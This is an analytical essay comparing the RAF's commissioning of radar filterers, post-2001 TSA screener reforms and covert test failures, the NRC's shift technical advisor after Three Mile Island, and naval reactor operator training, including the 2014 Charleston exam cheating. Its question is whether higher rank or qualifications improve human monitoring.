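The sources give different reasons for making filterers officers. According to the Air Ministry, they needed authority over other people. According to RAFFCA's article, the RAF raised their status to recognise the task's importance. If the Air Ministry is right, the commission was part of the remedy. If the purpose was recognition, the commission may have helped mainly by attracting graduates, and higher pay might have done the same.

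### What a commission did not fix

The RAF still had to find people who could filter. Its Personnel Selection Centre at Uxbridge had only a vague idea of what the job required and thought stockbrokers would be best at it. The stockbrokers were able men but unsuited to the work. The scientists and the Cambridge Psychological Laboratory then devised tests of intelligence, character and attainment for the centre to give to recruits. The Air Ministry does not say how well the scores predicted performance at the map table. A short trial at filtering might have predicted it better, since a short version of the job was the best quick predictor of how Peltier and Becker's students performed.

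Bunker 13's page is more favourable to the stockbrokers. It says most of the senior male officers in the filter rooms came from the stock market and calls the choice an inspiration. But it is describing controllers and liaison officers, who did different jobs from the filterers, so both accounts could be right. The page also says, without giving evidence, that male filterers, mostly well over thirty, were far too slow in busy periods and had to leave the table. If this is true, the most senior men available were a poor choice for a task that depended on speed.

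New officers also needed training. The filter officers who supervised the room had learned comparatively little about filtering or how radar worked, and the scientists on watch spent much of their time teaching them. The filter course at Bawdsey had to change in mid-1941, a year after the first selected officers took up their posts, because it contained too little radar theory for the growing traffic and the new types of station. Members of the research section taught all the theory on the first revised course.

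The RAF trained the people below the filterers as well. In 1941, the scientists rebuilt the course for plotters at Leighton Buzzard so that plotters would understand radar and the rest of the reporting system. They added an examination at the end, and intelligence tests to choose who went on to the filter course.

In the late summer of 1940, mass raids sometimes brought more traffic than the radar system could handle, even though selected officers were already working at the filter table. Scientists tested the radar operators, the plotters and the "tellers" who passed information on by telephone, to find out who was causing the delays. Their report that November proposed dividing the filtering between regions and reporting mass raids by simpler methods. It also proposed a console at each main radar station, where a specially trained officer would check outgoing information. Sholto Douglas,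 the commander of Fighter Command, wrote in a despatch in The Gazette that the RAF split the Stanmore filter room between the command's regional groups at the end of 1940. According to the Air Ministry, congestion would otherwise have made the central room less effective. Dividing the traffic reduced the load on each filterer, which could not be done by giving the job to officers.

The readings also improved. From the end of 1940, the scientists introduced a uniform system for calibrating the stations, which the Air Ministry calls probably their most important contribution to the warning chain's performance. It does not say the same of the commissioning of filterers.

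Some tasks were beyond even good filterers. In 1942, Fighter Command wanted to get its fighters over northern France into a good position before they met the enemy. The research section recommended better filterers for the busiest group, but soon decided that information from a filter room would always be too slow and inaccurate for this purpose. Douglas wanted positions accurate to within two miles and heights to within 1,000 feet, at a distance of at least 90 miles. The scientists proposed a new kind of radar station with its own height-finder and a direct line to the group's operations room, which would bypass the filter room.

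### Separating rank from selection and training

An anonymous post on an aviation forum, *Happy 75th Anniversary to all RAF Fighter Controllers and ABMs* (2015), claims that the filter room "improved dramatically" once the 15 officers arrived. Neither the post nor the accounts of the change by the Air Ministry, Willbond and RAFFCA give figures. If anyone recorded track accuracy before and after June 1940, the figures may be in *Radar in Raid Reporting*, an official history in the RAF's *Thematic Studies*.

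The RAF could have made such a measurement using its own aircraft. It knew what they were doing, whereas nobody knew the true height of most German aircraft. The scientists sometimes telephoned the base of a friendly formation to ask how many aircraft were in it, and compared the answer with what the radar stations had reported. Enough of these checks would have worked as a seeded test of the filter room. But they would not have isolated the effect of rank, because the RAF changed rank, selection and training together in June 1940 and then faced much heavier raids.

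The scientists who filtered well were civilians, so doing the job well did not require a commission, and the stockbrokers were unsuited to it despite being commissioned. Ability therefore seems to have come from aptitude and knowledge of radar, and rank at most helped the RAF attract people who had them.

Rank may have done more for the filterers' authority. The evidence is the scientists' observation that stations and plotters did not respect NCOs, which they made while arguing for the change. A standing order requiring stations to answer a filterer's questions might have achieved as much, much as airline procedures let a junior pilot challenge a captain. It would have been cheaper than a commission, though perhaps less reliable among servicemen used to judging an order by the rank of the person who gave it.

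The RAF soon found again that experience in a related job can be of little use. In late 1940, it opened radar stations that could follow aircraft over land at night, and it needed people to guide fighters from them. It chose sector controllers, who already directed fighters from a map table. Willbond reports that they had varied success because controlling an interception takes specialised skills. There were also too few of them, so the RAF began to train beginners.

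In 1941, the RAF commissioned members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force to take over filtering and release the men for service overseas. The job stayed at officer rank.

### From contractors to federal screeners

Before September 2001, airlines were responsible for screening passengers at American airports, and most of them hired private contractors to do it. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2000 that many screeners could earn more at the airport's fast-food restaurants. Turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged 126 per cent a year.

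The same auditors reported that screeners missed 13 per cent of the dangerous objects that government inspectors carried through checkpoints in 1978, and 20 per cent in 1987. They also warned that screeners did significantly worse when the tests more closely resembled what a terrorist might try. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to get objects past the screeners.

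In November 2001, Congress passed a law that created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made most screeners federal employees. The screeners received better pay, underwent background checks and had to complete at least 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of on-the-job training. The government also took over managing checkpoints from airlines, which had reasons to keep screening cheap and queues short. If detection had improved, nobody could have said which change was responsible.

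The law did allow a narrower comparison. Five airports kept private contractors under TSA supervision, and the contractors had to match federal pay and meet the same standards. In 2004, Clark Kent Ervin, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that private and federal screeners performed about equally poorly. When the auditors compared them again in 2012, after more airports had joined the scheme, private screeners did slightly better on some measures and slightly worse on others, and the auditors could not attribute the differences to the type of employer. Since pay and training were similar, these results suggest that federal employment itself made little difference. They cannot show whether the well-paid screeners, private or federal, were better than the badly paid contractors of 2000.

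### Sixty-seven failures in seventy tests

The best-known results came in June 2015. In *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 out of 70 attempts. Officials who knew the contents of an unfinished report by the inspector general had leaked the figures, and government officials then confirmed them to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). The report itself was classified (Government Executive, *TSA Chief Notes Progress After January's Passenger Screening Debacle*, 2015), and John Roth, the inspector general by then, declined to discuss the details in public.

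Roth's later testimony to Congress differs from the original ABC story in some details. ABC described testers who set out to beat the system at dozens of airports. Roth (2015) described multiple tests at eight airports by auditors from his office who had no special knowledge or training. His version is more worrying for the TSA, because a trained attacker would presumably do at least as well as an auditor.

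Screening failed in 67 of 70 tests, or about 96 per cent. If the tests were a random sample of attempts, the true detection rate was probably between 1 and 12 per cent, so bad luck cannot explain the result. But the figure measures the whole checkpoint, as Roth said was intended. He found faults in the technology and the TSA's procedures as well as human error, and some layers of security were missing. Roth (2016), in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, adds that the tests covered automated target recognition, the software that marks suspicious areas on a body scan. If the software marks nothing, a better-paid or better-educated screener looking at the same display also sees no area to search. Covert tests also give only a hit rate, so they cannot show whether the screeners failed to recognise the objects or were reluctant to stop people.

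Some of the airports used private screeners, and Roth reported that the results were consistent across all eight. This fits the earlier finding that the employer makes little difference, but it is weak evidence, because a test that almost everybody fails cannot show who is better. If the 70 tests were evenly spread, each airport had about nine. An airport that caught 5 per cent of objects would have a 63 per cent chance of missing all nine, and one that caught 15 per cent would still have a 23 per cent chance.

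This time the government replaced the person at the top and left the screeners' tier as it was. *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015) reports that Homeland Security reassigned the TSA's acting head. Naylor (2015) reported for National Public Radio that his successor promised Congress changes. By that autumn, Roth was encouraged by the agency's response and hoped it had stopped ignoring his findings.

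Roth's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Smith (2017) reports in *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* that a source told ABC News the failure rate was around 80 per cent. The office again attributed the failures to the screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and the full report was again classified. A fall from 96 to 80 per cent would be a real improvement if both rounds used the same objects and hid them equally well, but the public accounts don't include those details.

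Checked baggage screening has had similar problems. Gawker's *Guess How Often the TSA Missed Fake Bombs in Undercover Security Test* quotes an ABC report that the inspector general found no noticeable improvement since 2009, although the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training. Training received only 2 per cent of that money, so the result is better evidence about the equipment than about what well-trained screeners could do.

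### Status and everything that came with it

The RAF and Congress both changed far more than status. The RAF based its selection on the job's requirements, at least once its scientists became involved. They knew that a filterer had to weigh unreliable readings, so they recruited people with mathematical or scientific training and later tested for aptitude. Congress set general standards for a respectable workforce. Background checks and better pay may well have reduced turnover and kept out dishonest applicants, but neither measures whether a person can find a weapon in a cluttered X-ray image.

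Authority also mattered more in the filter room than in passenger screening. A filterer depended on people at distant stations who could ignore an NCO. A screener, whether private or federal, could already stop a passenger and have a bag searched, and more authority does not help a screener who misses the weapon.

After replacing its staff, the RAF also kept changing the conditions they worked under. It calibrated the radar, divided the traffic and, when filtering was too slow, built a station that did not need filtering. Federal screeners also got new machines, but searching for very rare objects remained difficult. The 2015 tests found that their technology and procedures were also failing, and changing the screeners' employer would not fix those problems.

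Before it created a new tier, the RAF could have given its existing NCOs an aptitude test and commissioned those who passed. That would have given the necessary authority to men who already had experience in the filter room. It would also have shown how many of the failures were due to rank and how many to selecting men without testing whether they could filter.

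## Adding an engineer to advise the operators

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left the operators of American reactors in their jobs and required plants to add an engineer to each shift. This shift technical advisor (STA) would help the operators understand what was happening but could not give them orders. Unlike the RAF, which had given its filterers rank as well as knowledge, the NRC tried to supply only knowledge.

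### A misleading water level

In Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, pumps drove water through the reactor core at about 300°C. A pressure of about 150 atmospheres kept the water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, connected to the same circuit, held water with steam above it, and heating or cooling this tank controlled the pressure. No gauge showed how much water covered the core. The operators judged it from the water level in the pressuriser, which was a good guide as long as water wasn't boiling elsewhere in the circuit.

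At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied the steam generators with water stopped. The reactor's own water grew hotter, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on the pressuriser opened. The reactor then shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again within seconds but stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which indicated only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators thought the valve had closed.

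Water and steam escaped through the valve, and the pressure fell. Water at 300°C boils once the pressure drops below about 85 atmospheres, so steam formed in other parts of the circuit and pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level there rose while the total amount of water shrank. According to the EPRI Journal (1980), coolant was escaping while standard readings suggested that the system was overfilling.

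The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could not control the pressure. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water into the circuit, so within five minutes the operators shut down one pump and reduced the flow from another. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

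The operators knew something was wrong, since more than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, but they misdiagnosed the problem and their intervention made the accident worse. If they had been overfilling the system, the pressure should have risen along with the level, but the pressure was falling. Anyone who looked up the pressure and temperature in a table of boiling points could have seen that the water was about to boil. The pipe leading from the valve was also hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and the operators were used to a high temperature reading.

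### Operators who had passed their examinations

In October 1979, a commission appointed by President Carter and led by the mathematician John Kemeny called the operators' training "greatly deficient". The training may have been adequate for normal running, but it paid too little attention to serious accidents. It still met the NRC's standard, and the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the NRC's licensing examinations. All four men on duty had also served on navy reactors.

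The operators had met the required standard of competence, but that standard did not cover the accident that happened, so replacing them with other licensed operators would probably have made little difference. The NRC's own special inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 and blamed the industry's main safety problems more on management than on equipment.

The same misunderstanding had also occurred before. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators there cut back the emergency water too. They recognised the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor had been running at low power, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that operators might repeat the mistake in a more dangerous situation. His warning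 did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

It is less clear that the control room needed someone with an engineer's education. The operators closed a back-up valve and stopped the leak at 6:22, apparently at the suggestion of a shift supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. He came from the same tier as the man in charge. He may have succeeded because he had not spent two hours believing that the system was too full. If so, a second operator with no other duties might have served as well as an engineer.

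### Why the NRC chose an advisor

An NRC task force recommended the STA in July 1979, four months after the accident. The NRC (1979) then wrote to all operating plants, before either inquiry had reported, and gave them 30 days to commit to the task force's requirements. It had reconsidered the proposal after comments from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel that reviews reactor safety for the NRC. It still thought an STA was the best way to get engineering competence on site in the short term, but it was willing to consider companies' alternatives if they could provide the same functions.

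One of these functions was accident assessment: working out what was happening during an emergency and advising the shift supervisor. At Three Mile Island, this might have led someone to compare the pressure with the boiling point. The other was operating experience assessment, the study of past events for lessons that could prevent future ones. Through it, the crew might have learned about Davis-Besse before their own valve stuck. The engineer could also do this work during the long periods when a plant was running normally, and so would have useful work between emergencies.

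A shift technical advisor (STA) needed a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and specific training in the plant's layout, its instruments and how it behaved during accidents, but not an operator's licence. The STA was originally meant to be independent of the operations staff, and so able to consider the whole plant while the operators worked through their procedures. The shift supervisor remained in command. NRC's *The Role of Shift Technical Advisors and Importance of Reporting Operational Events* (1981), a circular to the plants, reminded them that "the position is one of advisor".

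Replacing the operators with engineers would have been slower and riskier than adding an advisor, which kept the experienced crew on shift. Few engineers held an operator's licence, and a graduate who understood boiling would still have needed a long time to learn a particular plant's controls. The safeguards committee later warned against sudden changes that would reduce the operating experience on shift.

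According to the NRC's *Task I.A.2*, plants also had to add heat transfer, fluid flow and thermodynamics to their operator training, and teach operators how to use plant systems to control an accident that had badly damaged the core. From August 1980, new operators had to spend three months in the control room as an extra person on shift. The task force's other requirements included a direct indication of whether the relief valve was open and a meter showing how close the water was to boiling.

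These changes make it hard to judge the STA by the absence of another Three Mile Island. An operator with a reliable valve indicator and a boiling-point meter might not need an engineer to diagnose the same accident. An STA would be most useful in an accident that the new instruments and training were not designed for.

### Advisors whom the crews did not consult

Problems appeared quickly. In its 1981 circular, the NRC reported that crews did not routinely ask STAs for advice about potential safety problems, and that they set too high a threshold for how serious an event had to be before involving them. Many plants had not properly defined the STA's duties or how the STA should work with the shift supervisor. The NRC believed these problems were fairly widespread.

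A crew that did not consult its STA could easily go on that way. A new engineering graduate knows more thermodynamics than the shift supervisor but less about which gauges stick and which pumps are slow to start, so the crew has a sensible reason not to rely on the graduate's advice. But if nobody consults the STA about small problems, the STA learns little about the plant and the crew never finds out whether the advice is any good. The crew is then unlikely to consult the STA for the first time during an emergency. If the operators also think graduates will take the supervisors' jobs, they have little reason to teach the STA about the plant.

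The NRC's circular is better evidence about these working relationships than about the STA's effect on safety. Inspectors could find out whether crews asked for advice, but not whether asking would have changed the outcome. The circular also did not include the number of plants with these problems.

Serious emergencies are also rare. Suppose a plant needs an engineer's diagnosis to avoid a major accident once every 50 years. Ten plants with STAs for four years would have 40 plant-years of experience, with about a 45 per cent chance that none had needed the engineer. A record with no rescues would therefore be consistent with either a useless post or one that would eventually prevent a disaster. Simulator tests could have distinguished these cases much sooner. A plant could have run unfamiliar accidents with an STA in some sessions and without one in others, then compared the number of correct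 diagnoses.

Many plants trained STAs separately from the crews they would advise, so they often missed the chance to learn from simulators. Partlow (1992), in *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*, passed on an NRC staff paper that criticised this practice. The staff thought STAs should train with their own shifts and take part in the simulator sessions used to re-examine licensed operators. The staff also noted that people at several plants appeared to lack confidence in the STA.

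### One job or two

A company could avoid some of these problems by giving the STA's job to a senior operator with a degree. The crew would already know this person, who would also have the authority to act on the diagnosis. But the same person could not both command the crew and stand apart from it. In *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984), members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards disagreed about which mattered more.

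The committee as a whole supported letting companies combine the jobs. It hoped that higher qualifications would bring better pay and status, which would attract better people to the plants. Harold Lewis complained that the committee had preferred the combined job in 1982 but no longer said so, and he reaffirmed that he still preferred it. David Ward, the acting chairman, wanted eventually to abolish the STA and require shift supervisors to have engineering degrees. He thought it better to combine analytical ability with a supervisor's authority than to have another engineer act as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. For deeper technical help, he preferred an on-site engineering department that was always on call.

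Jesse Ebersole opposed combining the jobs. He accepted that some inexperienced STAs met the requirements on paper but did more harm than good in the control room, and he suspected they had made the combined job look attractive. He still thought a crew needed an independent view, and cited the airliner that took off from Washington in January 1982 with ice on its wings and hit the 14th Street bridge. He thought a third person in the cockpit with a different perspective would have prevented the accident.

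Ebersole's example also shows a weakness in his case. The copilot questioned the engine readings during the take-off run, and the captain carried on. A third person might have noticed the problem sooner or added weight to the copilot's doubts, but the captain could have ignored that person too. Ward's supervisor would not need to persuade anyone, but might persist with a mistaken diagnosis because nobody else would have the job of questioning it.

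The NRC allowed both arrangements in its *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* of October 1985. It preferred a "dual-role" shift technical advisor (STA), a senior operator with either a professional engineer's licence or a degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science. A plant could instead keep a separate, dedicated STA, who was supposed to take an active part in the shift's normal work. The NRC's staff had expected an earlier version of the dual-role job to improve diagnosis on shift and bring each company's operators and engineers closer together.

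Most plants did not adopt the preferred option. In May 1991, NRC staff found that 32 operating reactors used only dual-role shift technical advisors (STAs), while 79 had dedicated ones. At 20 of those 79, the STA was on call and spent much of the shift outside the control room, sometimes in sleeping quarters provided for people on 24-hour duty. The staff also found 15 reactors where the dedicated STA's duties included no significant role in the shift's work.

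Plants generally expected an on-call STA to reach the control room within ten minutes of the start of an abnormal event. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the emergency water within five minutes, so an STA who took ten would have arrived too late to stop them, but would still have had about two hours to find the open valve. The STA would first have had to learn the state of the plant, perhaps from operators who were sure that it held too much water. NRC staff wanted dedicated STAs to read the plant's logs and attend shift handovers so that they would already know its condition when an emergency began.

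The dual-role STA, by contrast, knew the plant and the crew but was often busy when the crew needed an independent assessment. According to Partlow, the senior operator's switch to the STA role could leave too few people to direct the crew, read out procedures and work the controls. Some dual-role STAs also had to notify outside authorities. The minimum crew for one running reactor is two senior operators and two operators. A dedicated STA adds a fifth person, while a dual-role STA is one of the four. NRC's *Issue 175* records that events at several plants later raised doubts about whether the minimum shift was large enough.

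Even dedicated STAs sometimes ended up doing work the crew was too busy to do. In June 1991, lightning started a fire at the Yankee-Rowe plant in Massachusetts and cut off its outside power and normal telephones. Two members of the five-man fire brigade could not respond because they had to start an emergency pump. Once the plant was initially stable, the shift supervisor sent the STA to another part of the site to telephone a report to the plant manager. This was a reasonable use of a spare person, but it took the advisor out of the control room.

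At Vermont Yankee, the company planned to have its shift technical advisor (STA) lead the fire brigade during fires, arguing that this made the best use of the person's expertise. NRC staff objected that a fire might cause an event that needed an accident assessment. But because they were already reviewing the whole STA policy, they took no further action against the plant at the time.

The STA's place in the organisation involved a similar compromise. At some plants, STAs reported to managers outside operations, which could make the STAs more objective about the operators' decisions but also make the operators less willing to accept them. NRC staff did not identify one reporting line that solved both problems.

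### Degrees and operating experience

In January 1986, the NRC's commissioners went further and told their staff to prepare a rule requiring a degree in engineering or physical science for anyone applying to become a senior operator after 1 January 1991. According to the NRC's *Issue 134*, the NRC would accept no equivalent qualification after that date, though people who already had a senior licence could keep it. Applicants with degrees would still need two years of experience at nuclear plants, including at least one at a similar commercial reactor running at more than 20 per cent of full power.

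This would gradually have replaced the senior tier with graduates. The NRC considered several options in 1987 but withdrew the proposal in August 1989. It instead issued a policy statement on education that created no new requirements. The commissioners still believed that engineering knowledge on shift affected safety. They wanted each shift to have a team of licensed staff that combined academic knowledge with training on the plant and substantial practical experience. The statement also encouraged companies to help licensed operators earn degrees and move into management.

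The main argument for requiring degrees concerns unfamiliar accidents. A procedure works when its author has foreseen the problem and the operators recognise which procedure applies. When neither is true, someone has to reason from the physics of the plant, as Bainbridge expected human monitors to do when automation failed. A supervisor who can do this does not have to wait for an advisor or decide whether to trust one. Better-educated supervisors might also find it easier to discuss problems with the company's engineers.

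Supporters of operating experience could answer that much of a degree is useless in a control room and that it leaves out much that is essential. Even the safeguards committee, which wanted better-educated supervisors, described the bachelor's degree as "necessary but not a sufficient requirement". An experienced operator knows the plant's normal behaviour and may notice a small change before an engineer would. A degree requirement could also drive away capable operators who have no prospect of promotion, and the plant would lose the people who train new operators.

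The Three Mile Island operators needed only a little physics. They had to understand that hot water boils when its pressure falls and that the steam can push up the level in the pressuriser. A company can teach operators this without sending them to university for four years. It is harder to know how much general scientific knowledge helps in an accident nobody thought to include in the course. A useful study would compare graduates and non-graduates with the same plant training and years of experience on simulated faults that neither group had seen. Without that evidence, the 1989 compromise was sensible because it kept engineering knowledge on the shift and did not make a degree the only route to a senior licence.

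The STA post also spread to facilities that were not required to have one. The US Department of Energy required STAs only at its Category A reactors, but its *Guide to good practices for the selection, training, and qualification* of STAs notes that many of its other nuclear facilities adopted the post too. Their managers apparently thought independent advice was worth having, although the post's adoption does not show that the advice improved diagnosis.

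### Staffing rules in 2026

Existing American power reactors still follow the staffing rule that the commissioners approved in April 1983. According to NRC's *Task I.A*, most of the rule's requirements were already in the plants' technical specifications, the detailed conditions attached to their licences. World Nuclear News' *Staffing levels steady at US plants* explains that the minimum number of licensed staff depends on how many reactors are running and how many control rooms they use. A site with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on shift.

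The NRC considered including STAs in the 1983 rule, but the table of minimum numbers covers only operators and senior operators. Technical specifications instead normally require someone to advise the shift on how heat and water move through the reactor, reactor engineering and plant analysis. This person must meet the qualifications in the 1985 policy statement and may be a senior operator or a dedicated STA.

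Since 2026, companies that build new reactors have had another licensing option. The NRC's commissioners approved the new rules, 10 CFR Part 53, on 26 March. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* dates their publication to 30 March, but the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* gave a planned date of 3 April. The NRC said the rules would take effect 30 days after publication, so in late April or early May. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) stresses that the rules are optional and leave the older licensing routes in place.

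Part 53 puts more weight on whether engineering help is available than on who provides it. It lets each company explain how its operators will get that help, much as the NRC was willing to consider alternatives to the STA in 1979. A company might rely on an engineer on shift or on Ward's engineering department, but it would have to show that the help could arrive in time. An engineer on the telephone might be enough for a reactor that heats up slowly over several days, but the operators at Three Mile Island made their most damaging decision within minutes.

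The new rules also change who needs an individual licence. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, a summary on a regulatory news site, reports that they allow "generally licensed reactor operators", smaller crews and remote operation. The regulation itself grants a general licence, so the NRC does not license each operator individually. In its 2024 proposal, the NRC limited this arrangement to "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which do not depend on operators to stay safe in an accident. Other plants would still have needed individually licensed operators and senior operators.

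This follows the same reasoning as Bainbridge's exception for processes that can shut themselves down simply and cheaply. If a reactor can cool itself, its operators need less skill in diagnosing accidents. But the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island also started automatically, and the operators turned them down because they misunderstood the water level. A self-cooling reactor can safely do without an engineer's diagnosis only if its operators cannot disable the systems that protect it.

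## Training the lower tier to a higher standard

The US Navy staffed its reactor panels with enlisted sailors, few of whom had been to university, and trained each of them for more than a year. It had been running reactors at sea for 24 years when the core melted at Three Mile Island, and it kept enlisted sailors at the panels while the NRC and its advisers argued about whether control room staff needed degrees.

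### Enlisted sailors at the reactor panel

Electrician's mates and electronics technicians with nuclear training operate a ship's reactor controls, propulsion and electrical systems, according to *Serving a core function*, a 2012 U.S. Navy recruiting page. On a submarine, an enlisted reactor operator watches the reactor panel and works its controls, while a commissioned officer, the engineering officer of the watch, supervises from the same room. A senior enlisted sailor, the engineering watch supervisor, walks around the machinery and checks the people on watch there. Enlisted sailors therefore do most of the detecting, and the officer approves or corrects their diagnosis.

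Recruits first learn a trade, then spend about six months at Nuclear Power School in Charleston, South Carolina. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory sends its civilian engineers to the same school, and its *Nuclear Operations Program* lists reactor dynamics, chemistry, heat transfer and fluid flow among the subjects they study. The enlisted course is less mathematical but also covers heat transfer and fluid flow. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told power plants to teach their operators these same two subjects.

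Sailors then spend about six months at a "prototype", a working reactor the Navy uses for training. They stand watches under instruction, get a qualified person to sign for each system they have learned, and take written and oral examinations. When they join a ship, they must qualify again on that ship's plant.

The supervising officers go through similar training. A board screens their records and the Navy interviews them in Washington. Those selected for submarines spend six months in the classroom and six at a prototype, according to the U.S. Navy's selection rules. They finish the prototype course by qualifying as engineering officer of the watch. The officer therefore knows how the plant works and has the authority to give orders, whereas the early shift technical advisors often lacked that authority and knew little about the plant.

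A fleet board of outside examiners also tests each nuclear ship's crew about once a year by staging drills and questioning the people on watch. If the crew does badly, the reactor may have to stay shut down until they have retrained.

The Navy says that its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident. Operator training cannot account for all of this good record, because the Navy also designs and maintains its reactors to its own standards. Luck may also have played a part. America's water-cooled power plants have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and if naval reactors melted down at the same rate, there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing none in 7,000. The four operators at Three Mile Island had served on navy reactors, so a high standard on one plant does not guarantee competence on another.

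### A file of old examination papers

In February 2014, a sailor at Charleston told superiors that colleagues were cheating on a qualification exam. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, the head of the Navy, told reporters that senior enlisted operators had allegedly shared the exam paper (transcript in Department of Defense, 2014). *Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* (Garamone, 2014) reported that the Navy was initially investigating about 30 of the site's 150 watchkeepers. By August, it was expelling at least 34 sailors, and ten others were under criminal investigation. According to *Navy boots 34 in cheating scandal* (Associated Press, 2014), the cheating ring had operated for at least seven years before anyone in charge found out.

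The sailors had a file of past examinations for engineering watch supervisors, with answer keys. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that the file probably went missing between 2004 and 2006. The accused were trying to qualify as instructors, so they might also fail to teach anything they had failed to learn.

Suppose 100 sailors sit a written exam and 80 of them are competent. If nobody cheats, and 95 per cent of the competent sailors and 20 per cent of the others pass, that makes 80 passes, made up of 76 good operators and four bad ones. If everyone has the answers, all 100 pass, including the 20 bad ones. A manager might take the rise in the pass rate from 80 to 100 per cent as a sign of better teaching. The written exam was not the only requirement at Charleston, so some of the sailors who cheated may have been good operators, but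 the Navy could no longer tell which from their marks.

Admiral John Richardson, who ran the reactor programme, met each of the accused. According to PBS, they told him they had seen little risk of getting caught, and that the site put its roughly 300 instructors under stress. Investigators found that the sailor who came forward had grown more afraid of being caught after reading about cheating at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The accused there were officers who stood watch over nuclear missiles, so making the reactor operators officers would not have ruled out cheating.

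The Navy had already been warned about cheating. After a scandal on an attack submarine in 2010, someone complained that cheating was pervasive in the submarine force's training examinations, for both officers and enlisted sailors. Investigators called the claim unsubstantiated and said the Navy had dealt with earlier episodes individually, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'*. They were investigating submarine crews, not the school in Charleston, where the file was already circulating.

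### Why Soviet officers did the technical work

The Soviet Navy also needed skilled operators, but it had less time to train them. In the 1960s it sent more ships to distant waters and fitted them with guided missiles, nuclear reactors and more complicated electronics. A new conscription law then cut service at sea from four years to three, according to the CIA's *Soviet Naval Training* (1977). To help make up for the lost time, the law also introduced compulsory military training before call-up (CIA, 1972). This training was generally poor. In 1983 a Soviet admiral wrote that 60 per cent of the instructors at the main organisation responsible for it were veterans of the Second World War.

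The Navy shortened its own courses for conscripts to about four to six months, including basic military training, and removed much of the theory. A diesel mechanic might study only one or two types of engine and need retraining if his ship had another. Conscripts made up about three-quarters of the Navy, and few of them stayed on.

Soviet naval officers did the skilled monitoring work that enlisted sailors were not competent to do. The CIA's *Soviet Naval Personnel* (1985) describes a five-man radar crew in which a junior lieutenant found the enemy aircraft, chose the targets and calculated their speed and direction. One seaman plotted the results, another replaced faulty modules, and the other two moved the radar, one up and down and the other left and right. Sonar operators reported when something appeared on their screens but were not allowed to identify it. An officer or warrant officer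 on the bridge decided whether it was a target.

The officers were well prepared for this. Most had spent five years at a naval school and held engineering degrees, and as juniors they took the same practical tests as the enlisted men. They might serve on one ship for up to ten years, so they knew its equipment. The arrangement let the Navy operate modern ships with a largely untrained crew, and the CIA thought it adequate for the short, defensive war near home the Soviets planned for.

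Using officers as technicians left most of them overworked, however, because they had to maintain the equipment, train each new intake of conscripts and command their units. The CIA thought that losing even a few of them in battle could cripple a ship, because the conscripts could not take over and officers in other departments had different specialties. It also expected tired officers to make more mistakes on a long deployment. In an earlier report, the CIA had found poor seamanship in the response to three emergencies, including the loss of a nuclear submarine in 1970 and a destroyer in 1974. It blamed insufficient training, but also poor coordination and interference from distant headquarters, so these accidents do not show what effect using officers as technicians had by itself.

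Both reports relied heavily on Soviet press articles, and the 1977 report also used accounts from defectors and Western attachés. The press often wrote about bad units, which may have made the Navy look worse than it was. But the basic division of work seems well established and was not confined to the Navy. Major Charles Bartles, whose article Task & Purpose summarises, writes that the Soviet forces had too little time to train conscripts on advanced equipment, so officers did work that sergeants did in Western armies.

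### Two collisions in 2017

American surface ships rely on trained enlisted sailors, but the officer of the deck, usually a junior officer, leads the watch that drives the ship. In 2017, two destroyers collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died.

USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan early on 17 June. The Navy's investigators found that *Fitzgerald* was obliged to keep clear and did not. The officer of the deck did not call the captain when other ships came close, although the captain's standing orders required it. The watch on the bridge and the team at the radar and plotting consoles below did not share what they knew, and neither group used its radar well.

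USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August. The captain, who was on the bridge, saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the speed. In the confusion, the watch mistakenly transferred steering to the second console, then believed the ship had lost its steering. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, a sailor slowed only one of its two propeller shafts, which helped turn the ship into the tanker's path. Some sailors on watch had come temporarily from a cruiser with different controls and had not been properly trained on the destroyer's.

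On *Fitzgerald*, the officers failed at a job that was already theirs. On *John S. McCain*, enlisted sailors made the errors at the consoles, but the officers beside them did not work out in time what had happened. Moving the duty to a higher rank would not have helped on *McCain*, because the most senior person on the ship was already supervising.

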